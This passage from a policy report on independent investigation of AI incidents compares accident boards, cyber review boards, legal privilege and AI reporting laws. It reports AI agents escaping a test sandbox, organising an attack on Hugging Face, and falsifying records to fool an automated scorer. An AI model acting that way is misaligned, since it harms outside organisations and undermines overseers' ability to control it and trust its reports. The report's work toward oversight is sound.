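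The board has kept working in the meantime. In August, three months after the Longview accident, it reported that an inspection months before the failure had found significant thinning of the tank's wall, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*. This early report is a good example of how a board can share an important fact while its investigation continues.

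The board's survival so far partly supports creating an AI board by statute. The administration could cut the Cyber Safety Review Board on its own, but it needed Congress to defund this one. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* points out that an administration can stall the board's work even if Congress funds it. One obvious way is to leave some of its five seats empty, since the president appoints the members.

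The chemical industry has not welcomed the proposed closure. The Chlorine Institute, which represents producers and distributors of chlorine, told The Spokesman-Review that it was "deeply concerned" and supported full funding. Another industry spokesperson praised the president's care with taxpayers' money but wanted the board to continue. Companies may prefer to have a board that explains accidents and can't fine them, rather than only regulators and courts. AI developers that want outsiders to trust them might come to the same view, but industry support may also be a sign that a board demands little of companies.

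Money is less clearly an obstacle for reviews of AI incidents. In six months, METR raised commitments worth about five times the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. But METR has no right to enter and no duty to investigate, and it can't get either through donations.

### Protected evidence in English healthcare

In 2017 the government set up a health investigator for England's hospitals, modelled on accident boards in aviation and other industries. In 2023 it replaced the investigator with an independent statutory body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). According to the UK government's fact sheet *Health Bill* (May 2026), HSSIB can enter premises and demand documents. It looks for lessons and does not assign blame.

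HSSIB offers witnesses what the law calls a safe space, which prohibits unauthorised disclosure of protected material from its investigations. A nurse can describe a mistake without expecting the account to reach an employer or a regulator. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) records that, in a parliamentary committee considering the bill, an MP recalled evidence from HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, about vulnerable staff who don't come forward for fear of reprisal. The minister agreed that this fear exists.

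Safe space helps investigators learn the truth but makes it harder for everyone else to check, much like the redactions in METR's reports. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, the shadow health minister, Caroline Johnson, raised concerns that HSSIB keeps some information secret. Patients and families may want to know who did what, and a report about general risks won't always tell them.

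In 2026, the government planned to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. A review had found that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements, and the government argued that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. It promised to keep the safe space by separating the investigators from the commission's other staff.

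Critics doubted that this would work. An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* pointed out that the commission has a legal duty to act on information it receives, so witnesses might worry that their evidence was no longer protected. Pulse reported that the commission itself had warned of a conflict between its investigating and regulating arms. The government dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

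The same conflict would arise if one AI agency investigated incidents and also decided whether developers could release their models. It exists in a milder form for METR's team at Anthropic. Even in a private interview, METR can promise confidentiality only by contract, and that probably wouldn't stop a court from demanding its notes. An employee with a career at stake might reasonably want the stronger protection HSSIB can give.

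### Following up recommendations

Investigators usually can't force anyone to act on their findings. Annex 13 requires a country that receives a safety recommendation to reply within 90 days and say what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing. The country must then monitor its own progress, and the investigators must keep a record of the replies.

The Chemical Safety Board keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied with the response. It recently found that Didion Milling, a grain company, had carried out all nine recommendations that followed a fatal dust explosion in 2017, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*. The board had less success when it asked government agencies to change their rules. In July 2024, it urged an oil industry association and two federal agencies to do more to promote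 valves that workers can close from a distance. Chemical Processing's *CSB Video Highlights Need for Remote Isolation at Chemical Facilities* reports that only the association has satisfied the board, with a new edition of its guidance in May 2026.

The counts of nine out of nine and one out of three are too small to give an overall acceptance rate, although TribLive reports that companies tend to adopt the board's guidance. An acceptance rate can also mislead, because a board could raise it by asking only for easy changes. The English review complained that recommendations had not led to tangible improvements, regardless of how the hospitals had replied.

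AI reviews could copy accident boards' follow-up without any new law. A contract could require the developer to publish a reply within 90 days and give the reviewers a few days' access to test each repair. Without these terms, a developer can announce improvements and leave the public to assume that they work, as with OpenAI's repairs after the monitoring test.

### Could an AI board work the same way?

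Arnold and Llerena want their proposed AI board to open investigations only on clear triggers and confine them to the incident. The aviation rules support the first limit more than the second, because Annex 13 lets investigators set the scope of an investigation according to the lessons they expect to learn. At OpenAI, a strict reading of "the incident" would again exclude the message boards that agents had used since May, even though those boards may explain how the agents came to organise the attack. The law could limit when the board may open an investigation without limiting which causes it may examine.

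A board about the size of the Chemical Safety Board could handle AI incidents if it investigated only unauthorized entry into real outside systems and could recruit people who understand models. Most of the incidents that developers are reportedly investigating would not qualify. Among the publicly known cases from 2026, probably fewer than a dozen would. Investigating every incident would take many more people. If the NTSB's 400 employees, from investigators to accountants, each work 250 days a year, its 2,500 cases get an average of 40 working days each. At that rate, 10,000 AI incidents would need 1,600 people.

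**Trade secrets.** AI developers have more to lose from a published report than aircraft makers do, because a few pages on how a model was trained might save a competitor months of work, while a rival can't build a jet engine from an accident report. The NTSB's rules partly address this problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a party can identify privileged content when it submits it, and the board reviews how relevant the content is and whether the public needs to see it. A similar AI board could read about the training of OpenAI's "highly-persistent" research model and decide how much to publish. But it would also hold several developers' secrets in one place, which would attract thieves. METR's security incidents show that this is a serious objection, though it is more a reason to improve security than a reason not to have a board.

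**Evidence held by the developer.** Air crashes rarely go unnoticed, and they leave evidence outside the airline's control, such as wreckage, radar data and air traffic recordings. In a security incident at an AI developer, the developer may hold much of the evidence. Hugging Face had some on its own machines, but other victims may notice nothing, and a board can't investigate an incident it never hears about. It would need the right to inspect developers' incident logs and to test the searches used to find those incidents.

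**Models that can be rerun.** AI investigators can put a model back in the same situation with no memory of the incident, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5, whereas air accident investigators can't do this with a flight crew. A board with the preserved model could measure how often the behaviour occurs, change one circumstance at a time and test a developer's fix before closing its recommendation. It would need the original tools and substantial computing power, and it would have to prevent a model known to attack outsiders from doing so again. It might be safest to run the model on the developer's own hardware, with the developer's engineers assisting as parties and the board choosing the experiments.

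It is less clear which country should investigate an AI incident. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft accident happened normally investigates, but an AI attack may start on a server in one country, pass through a second and damage a company in a third. If an accident happens outside any country's territory, the country where the aircraft is registered must investigate. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to the country of registration is the developer's home country. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that is the United States, which has no agency to investigate such incidents.

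## What reviews of cyberattacks show about secrecy and correction

The United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to investigate cyberattacks. The board, which lasted almost three years, combined federal officials with security experts from outside government. In its third review, it tested Microsoft's public explanation of a break-in and learned that the company had no evidence for a central part of it. Most companies that suffer a break-in never face such a review. Their lawyers usually run the investigation, and sometimes the lawyers make sure that nobody writes a report.

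### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email held in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

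The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token that proves who they are and signs it with a secret key so that nobody else can forge one. With Microsoft's key, the hackers could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant it also worked for government and company accounts.

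Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion, but the State Department did, because it paid extra for detailed logs of who had opened its mailboxes and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. The department contacted Microsoft on June 16.

### An explanation without evidence

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key. It published its answer on September 6 in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, an automatic snapshot of the crash, had wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers could have reached it through an engineer's account they had taken over. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this only the most probable route. But it presented the dump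 containing the key as something its investigation had found, and said it had fixed the faults that let the key into the dump and kept anyone from noticing.

Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It took more than six months to tell the public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11, 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| August 11, 2023 | The government announces the board's review |
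| September 6, 2023 | Microsoft publishes the crash-dump explanation |
| November 2023 | Microsoft tells the board that the explanation is inaccurate |
| March 5, 2024 | Microsoft tells the board that it will update the post in the "near future" |
| March 12, 2024 | Microsoft publishes a correction |
| March 20, 2024 | Date on the board's report |
| April 2, 2024 | The government publishes the report |

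Microsoft corrected the post 188 days after publishing it, and only after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board rightly disagreed, because customers who think a company has found the hole and closed it will judge their risk differently from customers who know that hackers got the key by an unknown route and might be able to do it again.

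Microsoft's initial advice had already led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect, wrongly, that the hackers were stealing tokens from people's phones and other devices. The centre lost two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could.

Microsoft's correction was also rather grudging. Microsoft placed it above the old text and wrote that its "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors had let the key out and the hackers had obtained it through the engineer's account. That may be right, but when the board finished its review, Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had moved the key inappropriately.

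Outsiders had doubted the September post from the start. *Storm-0558 Update*, by the cloud security company Wiz, praised Microsoft's openness but said the post raised as many questions as it answered. Wiz could hardly have discovered from outside that the crash dump was missing. The board found out because it could question Microsoft in private.

Anthropic also had to withdraw part of an early explanation, but did so 41 days after its July disclosure. Both companies discovered their own mistakes while an outside review was under way or in preparation. Two cases can't show that reviews make companies correct themselves sooner, though a company has more reason to correct its account quickly if it expects someone to check it.

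A reviewer of an AI incident could ask the developer for the evidence behind each factual claim in its post-mortem. METR could not do this at OpenAI because the post-mortem was outside the scope of METR's review. If an OpenAI employee had told METR that a public statement was wrong, OpenAI could have redacted the admission as non-public information. A better contract would give the developer a week or two to correct any statement it knew to be false, and then let the reviewer publish the correction.

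### What the board could judge

The government published the board's report 235 days after announcing the review, going by the publication date in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. That was much longer than METR's 28 days at OpenAI, but the board's review covered the security of cloud identity systems in general as well as the intrusion.

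The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so a key it had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked two years later. It had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.

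The board could also compare Microsoft with its rivals, because it received evidence from 20 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Oracle. It found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. METR spoke only to OpenAI, so even with a wider scope it would have struggled to judge whether another developer would have restarted the tests on July 7.

Reviewers of an incident at an AI developer could use this method by asking other developers how they separate agents that share a package repository. Rivals have an interest in making their own practices look good, so the reviewers would also want to see documents and configurations.

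The board could not find out how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft no longer had the necessary logs. It recommended that cloud providers record all access to customers' business data, keep the logs for at least six months and give customers access to them at no extra charge. Six months would be too short for AI transcripts. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, and a six-month rule would have allowed it to delete the transcript by then.

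Missing evidence also limited the government's own technical work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks, could recreate only part of the attack without the stolen key. METR had a similar problem without OpenAI's research model.

### The board's weaknesses

The board relied on cooperation when it requested briefings and documents, and it thanked those who replied for their "voluntary participation". It praised Microsoft for cooperating fully, but when it asked in writing about correcting the September post, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information". The board could do little except ask again and publish the reply in its report.

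Publicity evidently had some effect on Microsoft, which sells to governments and was dealing with a board that included many senior officials. A company with less to lose might have ignored the board's questions. The board recommended that CISA check each year which security practices the major cloud providers follow and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. Reviewers of an AI developer could similarly publish a list of the developer's refusals, if their contract allowed it.

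The board's members could also have conflicts of interest. Of the twelve who took part in the Microsoft review, eight were federal officials, and the other four worked for a bank, the telecommunications company Verizon, a security nonprofit and a policy organisation. The board's next case concerned intrusions into telecommunications companies, where anyone employed by Verizon would have had an obvious conflict.

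The officials had conflicts of interest too. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had an official on the board, although all three had helped respond to the intrusion and later gave evidence to the board. Microsoft, which had nobody on the board, received most of the criticism. That criticism may be fair, since Microsoft lost the key, but the board was poorly placed to judge the agencies' performance.

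Critics also complained that the board wasn't open about how it chose its members and cases, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. Even its supporters were unclear about its record. A letter from four Democratic senators, reproduced in Falls Church News-Press' *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), credited the board with work on the SolarWinds hack. But MeriTalk lists the board's first two reviews as a flaw in the Log4j software and attacks by the Lapsus$ group, and the board counted the Microsoft case as its third.

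President Trump dismissed the board's members on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, along with the members of every other advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that had targeted telecommunications companies and Trump. A senior department official said in February that the board would return "at the right time". In March, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote that the board's structure might have kept it from doing its job, so a revived board might have looked quite different.

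The government doesn't appear to have announced a replacement for the review board. In November 2026 the White House set out measures to rebuild the country's cyber defences, including hundreds of new staff for CISA, which used to run the board and had lost about a third of its workforce. The measures reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* don't include a review board.

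METR could lose its access just as abruptly if a developer ended an agreement early. A contract should therefore let reviewers publish the facts they have established if the review stops before they finish.

### How lawyers keep an investigation private

Microsoft's answer about privileged information relied on a protection that companies routinely use after a break-in. "Legal privilege" here means two American rules that limit which documents one side in a lawsuit can demand from the other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with experts whom a lawyer needs to advise the client. Work-product immunity protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit.

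Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe how lawyers try to bring a technical investigation under these rules:

1. A company that suspects a break-in calls a law firm, often before anyone else.
2. The law firm hires forensic investigators, usually through a contract saying that they work at the lawyers' direction. Some lawyers insist on investigators who have never worked for the company, because a court may treat an existing supplier's work as ordinary business.
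3. The lawyers limit direct contact between the investigators and the company's staff.
4. They edit the investigators' draft, or tell the investigators not to write a report.
5. They restrict who inside the company sees the findings, and often refuse to give anything in writing to insurers, regulators or the police, because sharing it might end the protection.

Lawyers now direct a large share of investigations of cyberattacks. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations it carried out in 2020.

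Privilege doesn't make the underlying facts secret. People suing the company can often still get its network diagrams and system logs, but they may not get an expert's explanation of what those records mean.

### The Capital One ruling

In 2019, a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the breach, and together they hired the forensic company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report explaining which of the bank's defences had failed and what the bank should do next. Mandiant sent the report first to the law firm, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff.

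Customers sued Capital One over the breach and asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The court found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuits had been expected. It also noted that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management employees.

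The reasoning is sensible, since a bank would want to know how it lost its customers' data whether or not anyone sued. But it gave other companies a bad incentive, because sharing the report with the people who could fix the problem had made the report harder to protect in court.

### What 69 interviews found

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied how such rules affect investigations in practice by interviewing lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They began with law firms that appeared on several insurers' lists of approved lawyers, then added well-known specialists and people interviewees recommended. At least two of the three researchers joined each call, and one took notes because people were unwilling to be recorded. The researchers later sent every interviewee a summary of the findings and made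 minor changes in response.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would list all the client's "screw ups". One lawyer said about 75% of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% do now.

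When lawyers did allow a report, they shaped it closely. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several didn't want recommendations in writing, because a company that ignored one and then suffered another break-in would look negligent.

Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company had good defences. The worst failures, which others could learn the most from, were therefore the least likely to leave a record. A developer with a veto over outside reviews could distort the public record in the same way, but after cyberattacks the distortion starts earlier, because nobody writes the damaging report.

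Many of the lawyers thought investigators could give their advice orally, but the investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person listening might leave the company before finishing the repairs. Others said that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on, and that security staff found it harder to get money for improvements without a written recommendation.

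The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of why lawyers adopt them, but weaker evidence of how common they are. The researchers did not choose people at random and recruited partly through insurers' lists, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were especially likely to discourage reports. The researchers also left out companies' in-house lawyers, who might have described the client's interests differently. The study doesn't measure whether companies without written reports suffer more break-ins afterwards, although it gives good reasons to expect that they do.

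### The case for privilege

The main argument for privilege is that companies will investigate less candidly without it. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, argues that a company could reasonably fear that written evidence of its weaknesses will be used against it in court. The company may then avoid looking for weaknesses or writing down those it finds. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024), who are practising lawyers, add that the company has usually been the victim of a crime. They object to the Securities and Exchange Commission's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had been hacked, and argue that growing litigation and oversight are exposing victims to more risk.

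The argument is good, although lawyers have an interest in it, since privilege is a large part of why companies hire them to run investigations. The study partly supports it, because many of the lawyers had stopped commissioning reports when they lost confidence that a court would protect those reports. Weakening privilege further might lead to fewer reports instead of making more of them public.

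But strong privilege wouldn't give outsiders the findings either. Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving companies confidentiality for material produced while responding to an incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that investigators could write freely and talk to the people making repairs. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. The rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits is a similar compromise.

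The victim argument is also weaker when the intruder was a developer's own model. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, and secrecy at OpenAI would mainly have protected the company responsible. OpenAI could make the argument more convincingly about the damage the agents did to its own systems.

### Privilege in an AI review

Developers could not easily claim legal privilege over transcripts, because they record transcripts as a normal part of testing, before any lawyer is involved. A court applied similar reasoning to the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, which had a breach in 2015 and tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before the breach. The court rejected the claim because the audits were normal business functions, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them.

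If a developer's lawyers direct its internal investigation of an incident, they could claim privilege over interviews with engineers, the reconstructed timeline and drafts of the post-mortem. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic would then have no access to these documents.

Lawyers also have a legitimate reason to keep such documents from a reviewer. Sharing privileged legal advice with an outsider can end the privilege, so a document that OpenAI shared with METR might become available to anyone who sued OpenAI. Congress has made exceptions for some cybersecurity information that companies share with the government or with information-sharing organisations. It could make another for information shared with qualified AI reviewers.

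Until then, a contract can help by listing the records that the developer must provide regardless of who requested them, such as transcripts, system logs and a factual timeline. Engineers could write the timeline for the reviewers, separately from any analysis that lawyers needed to defend a lawsuit. The developer would also have to tell the reviewers when it withheld a document as privileged and what kind of document it was, so that readers of the final report could see how much the reviewers had not been shown.

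METR did not write its private report on the Hugging Face attack to help lawyers advise OpenAI, so by the reasoning in the Capital One case, a court might well order OpenAI to hand over that report too in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer at the next developer might therefore suggest that reviewers deliver their private findings orally. Reviewers should refuse, because without a written version nobody could later check what the developer had removed from the public report.

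### Investigators that card companies require

The payment-card industry limits a company's control over its own investigation without relying on a government. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the card companies can require the shop to hire a forensic investigator approved by the PCI Security Standards Council, the industry's standards body. The council's rules restrict the other business an investigator may have with the shop and set deadlines for starting work and reporting. The findings go to the card companies and the shop's bank as well as to the shop.

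The shop pays the investigator and can usually choose one from the list, so the investigator still has some reason to please it. But the shop can't keep the findings from the card companies. Under similar rules, OpenAI would have had to hire a reviewer that met outside standards of independence, and would not have controlled who received the full report. The public might have learned less, because reports under the card scheme go to businesses with money at stake and don't have to be published.

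Company lawyers can also be an obstacle. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues about a corporate lawyer who specialised in real estate, knew nothing about the card industry's standards and "was there to protect the brand".

The scheme works because few shops can do without card payments. It is less clear who has similar power over an AI developer. Cloud companies that sell access to models could demand independent reviews, but some of them own shares in the developers. Insurers could require a written report as a condition of paying for the response to an incident. But so far they have helped put lawyers in charge of investigations, and those lawyers often refuse to show insurers anything in writing.

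Developers could also set up a scheme together, with a list of approved reviewers and a rule that someone other than the developer assigns the reviewer. The list would be hard to fill, because a strict ban on other business with the developer would rule out METR for any incident at Anthropic. As with embedded evaluators, the conflict-of-interest rules might have to apply to individuals at first.

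## What laws, bills and voluntary pledges require

Card companies can insist on an investigation because shops need to accept cards. Governments could require one by law, but no American law seems to have required OpenAI to let METR in after the attack on Hugging Face. It is doubtful whether OpenAI even had to report the attack to an authority, as Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

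Four duties are easy to confuse here:

- Reporting an incident means telling an authority about it, usually in confidence.
- Submitting to an audit means letting an outsider check the company's practices, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- Admitting an investigator means giving outsiders access to the evidence about a particular incident.
- Publishing means letting the public read the result.

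A company can report every incident on time and pass every audit without any outsider reading a transcript of what its agents did. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would go further than the state laws.

| Instrument | Report an incident | Submit to audit | Admit an investigator | Publish the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
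| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every year, with assessments at least every six months for the largest developers | The Commerce Department can order an assessment after an incident | Audits and regular assessments within 30 days, with redactions |
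| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Within 15 days | Only to confirm that a company has obeyed an emergency order | The Department of Homeland Security can investigate and issue subpoenas | No |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | Promised, but not enforceable | No legal duty | No legal duty |

Coverage depends mostly on the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
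|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of models above the same threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force for these models |
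| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the largest | $1 million a day for most violations | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million to train | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Not passed |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

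### State laws

SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

A developer's report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. But the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

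Every three months, larger developers must also send California an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This could warn the state about a dangerous research model before an incident, but the developer writes the assessment itself.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a reportable incident in the same words as California does. New York will require the report sooner, which may help if an attack is still under way, but the state won't necessarily learn more. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for limiting how information that developers disclose about internal use can be shared. They worry that a finding relevant to national security could remain in an Illinois agency that lacks the expertise to act on it.

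Two other California bills concern auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Either bill might have increased the number of qualified reviewers, but they were not designed for investigating particular incidents.

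### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns this into deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

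The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also analyse the root cause, including what the model did and which safeguards failed. European officials could therefore learn far more than Californian ones, but they would still be relying on the developer's own account.

The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power that no American state in the table has. The Commission can use it when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. An expert with this power could have asked for OpenAI's research model, which METR never got to run. However, the power is mainly for testing models,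 and it doesn't clearly include the right to interview engineers about a restart they approved.

### The Hugging Face attack under California and EU law

OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on August 4. Nobody had died or been hurt, so the incident could qualify only under the law's clause on deception. That clause applies if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

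When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, METR reported that some agents had falsified records of their actions. Those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI was running the test, so a regulator could reasonably treat this as deceiving the developer. The test was also designed to measure hacking, not deception.

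The condition about catastrophe is harder to satisfy. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that hundreds of agents organised without being asked might well show that harm on that scale had become more likely. OpenAI could argue that it didn't, and would have made the first decision about whether to report the incident.

The 15-day deadline could also have let OpenAI report after METR had already published. METR learned about the falsified records on its last visit, on August 15 and 16, so if the 15 days started only when someone discovered the deception, OpenAI would have had until the end of August. Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of rule because a developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must file a report, and that report might be what prompts the investigation.

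If SB 53 did apply, California would have received the four items in a standard report, and the public would have had no right to read them. OpenAI had already announced roughly the same information on July 21. It could have kept the transcripts, the message board and the compromise of its own systems private.

If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU code would have required OpenAI to submit a first report by July 25 and to provide an analysis of the causes. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The case for reporting would have depended largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran the other agents. The Commission would have had to protect any trade secrets in the report and had no duty to publish the rest. It also couldn't have fined OpenAI in July,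 because its enforcement powers over these models began on August 2.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Under the bill, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have been due the same day, 72 hours after July 20.

The bill would probably have covered the attack, because it makes "loss of control" reportable even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define the term, but agents that leave a sandbox and break into another company would presumably qualify. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But the bill would have kept OpenAI's incident report confidential. Congress would receive only anonymous, combined information about incidents, once a year from 2028.

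After an incident report, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an assessment of any developer that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. A licensed "independent verification organization" would do the assessment and have the right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would have to tell readers about any important limits on its access.

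These assessors would also judge the developer's governance and monitoring. They could ask why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, a question that METR's agreement ruled out. They would send each regular report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove a finding before an official saw it.

The public version could leave out trade secrets and several other kinds of information, but only where reasonably necessary, and would have to describe and justify the cuts. Federal and state law officers could challenge a cut as too broad. The Under Secretary, who could read the full report, would then have 30 days to review the cut. METR had no such authority to appeal to when OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

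The bill still does not fully provide for investigating incidents. Its assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe, which doesn't necessarily require them to reconstruct what 700 agents did or why. The bill sets no deadline for an assessment ordered after an incident. Its duty to publish covers regular assessment reports but doesn't clearly extend to extra ones. Congress could fix the deadline and publication problems by adding a few sentences.

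The government would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and regular assessments would become compulsory a year after it licensed an assessor able to take on a client. Even if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the government met its deadline, the assessments would probably not become compulsory until mid-2028.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for omitting whistleblower protections that the sponsors had included in an earlier draft. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from firing them for doing so. This is a serious gap, because an employee may be the only person willing to report an incident that the company has decided doesn't qualify.

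### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could subpoena documents and testimony. After an emergency order from the department, the developer would have to preserve the model and the data recording its activity.

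These powers are close to an accident investigator's, but they might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, as were the Anthropic models that broke into four organisations. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's computers, but the bill contains no such provision.

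The exclusion sensibly spares developers from filing a report every time they provoke bad behaviour in a test. The printed text is also dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters could add that the exclusion stops applying once a model enters a real system outside the test.

The public might also learn little from an investigation under this bill. Developers' non-public submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and the department would have to report to Congress only if it issued an emergency order.

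Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. Senator Mark Warner's July bill would make incident reporting voluntary, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

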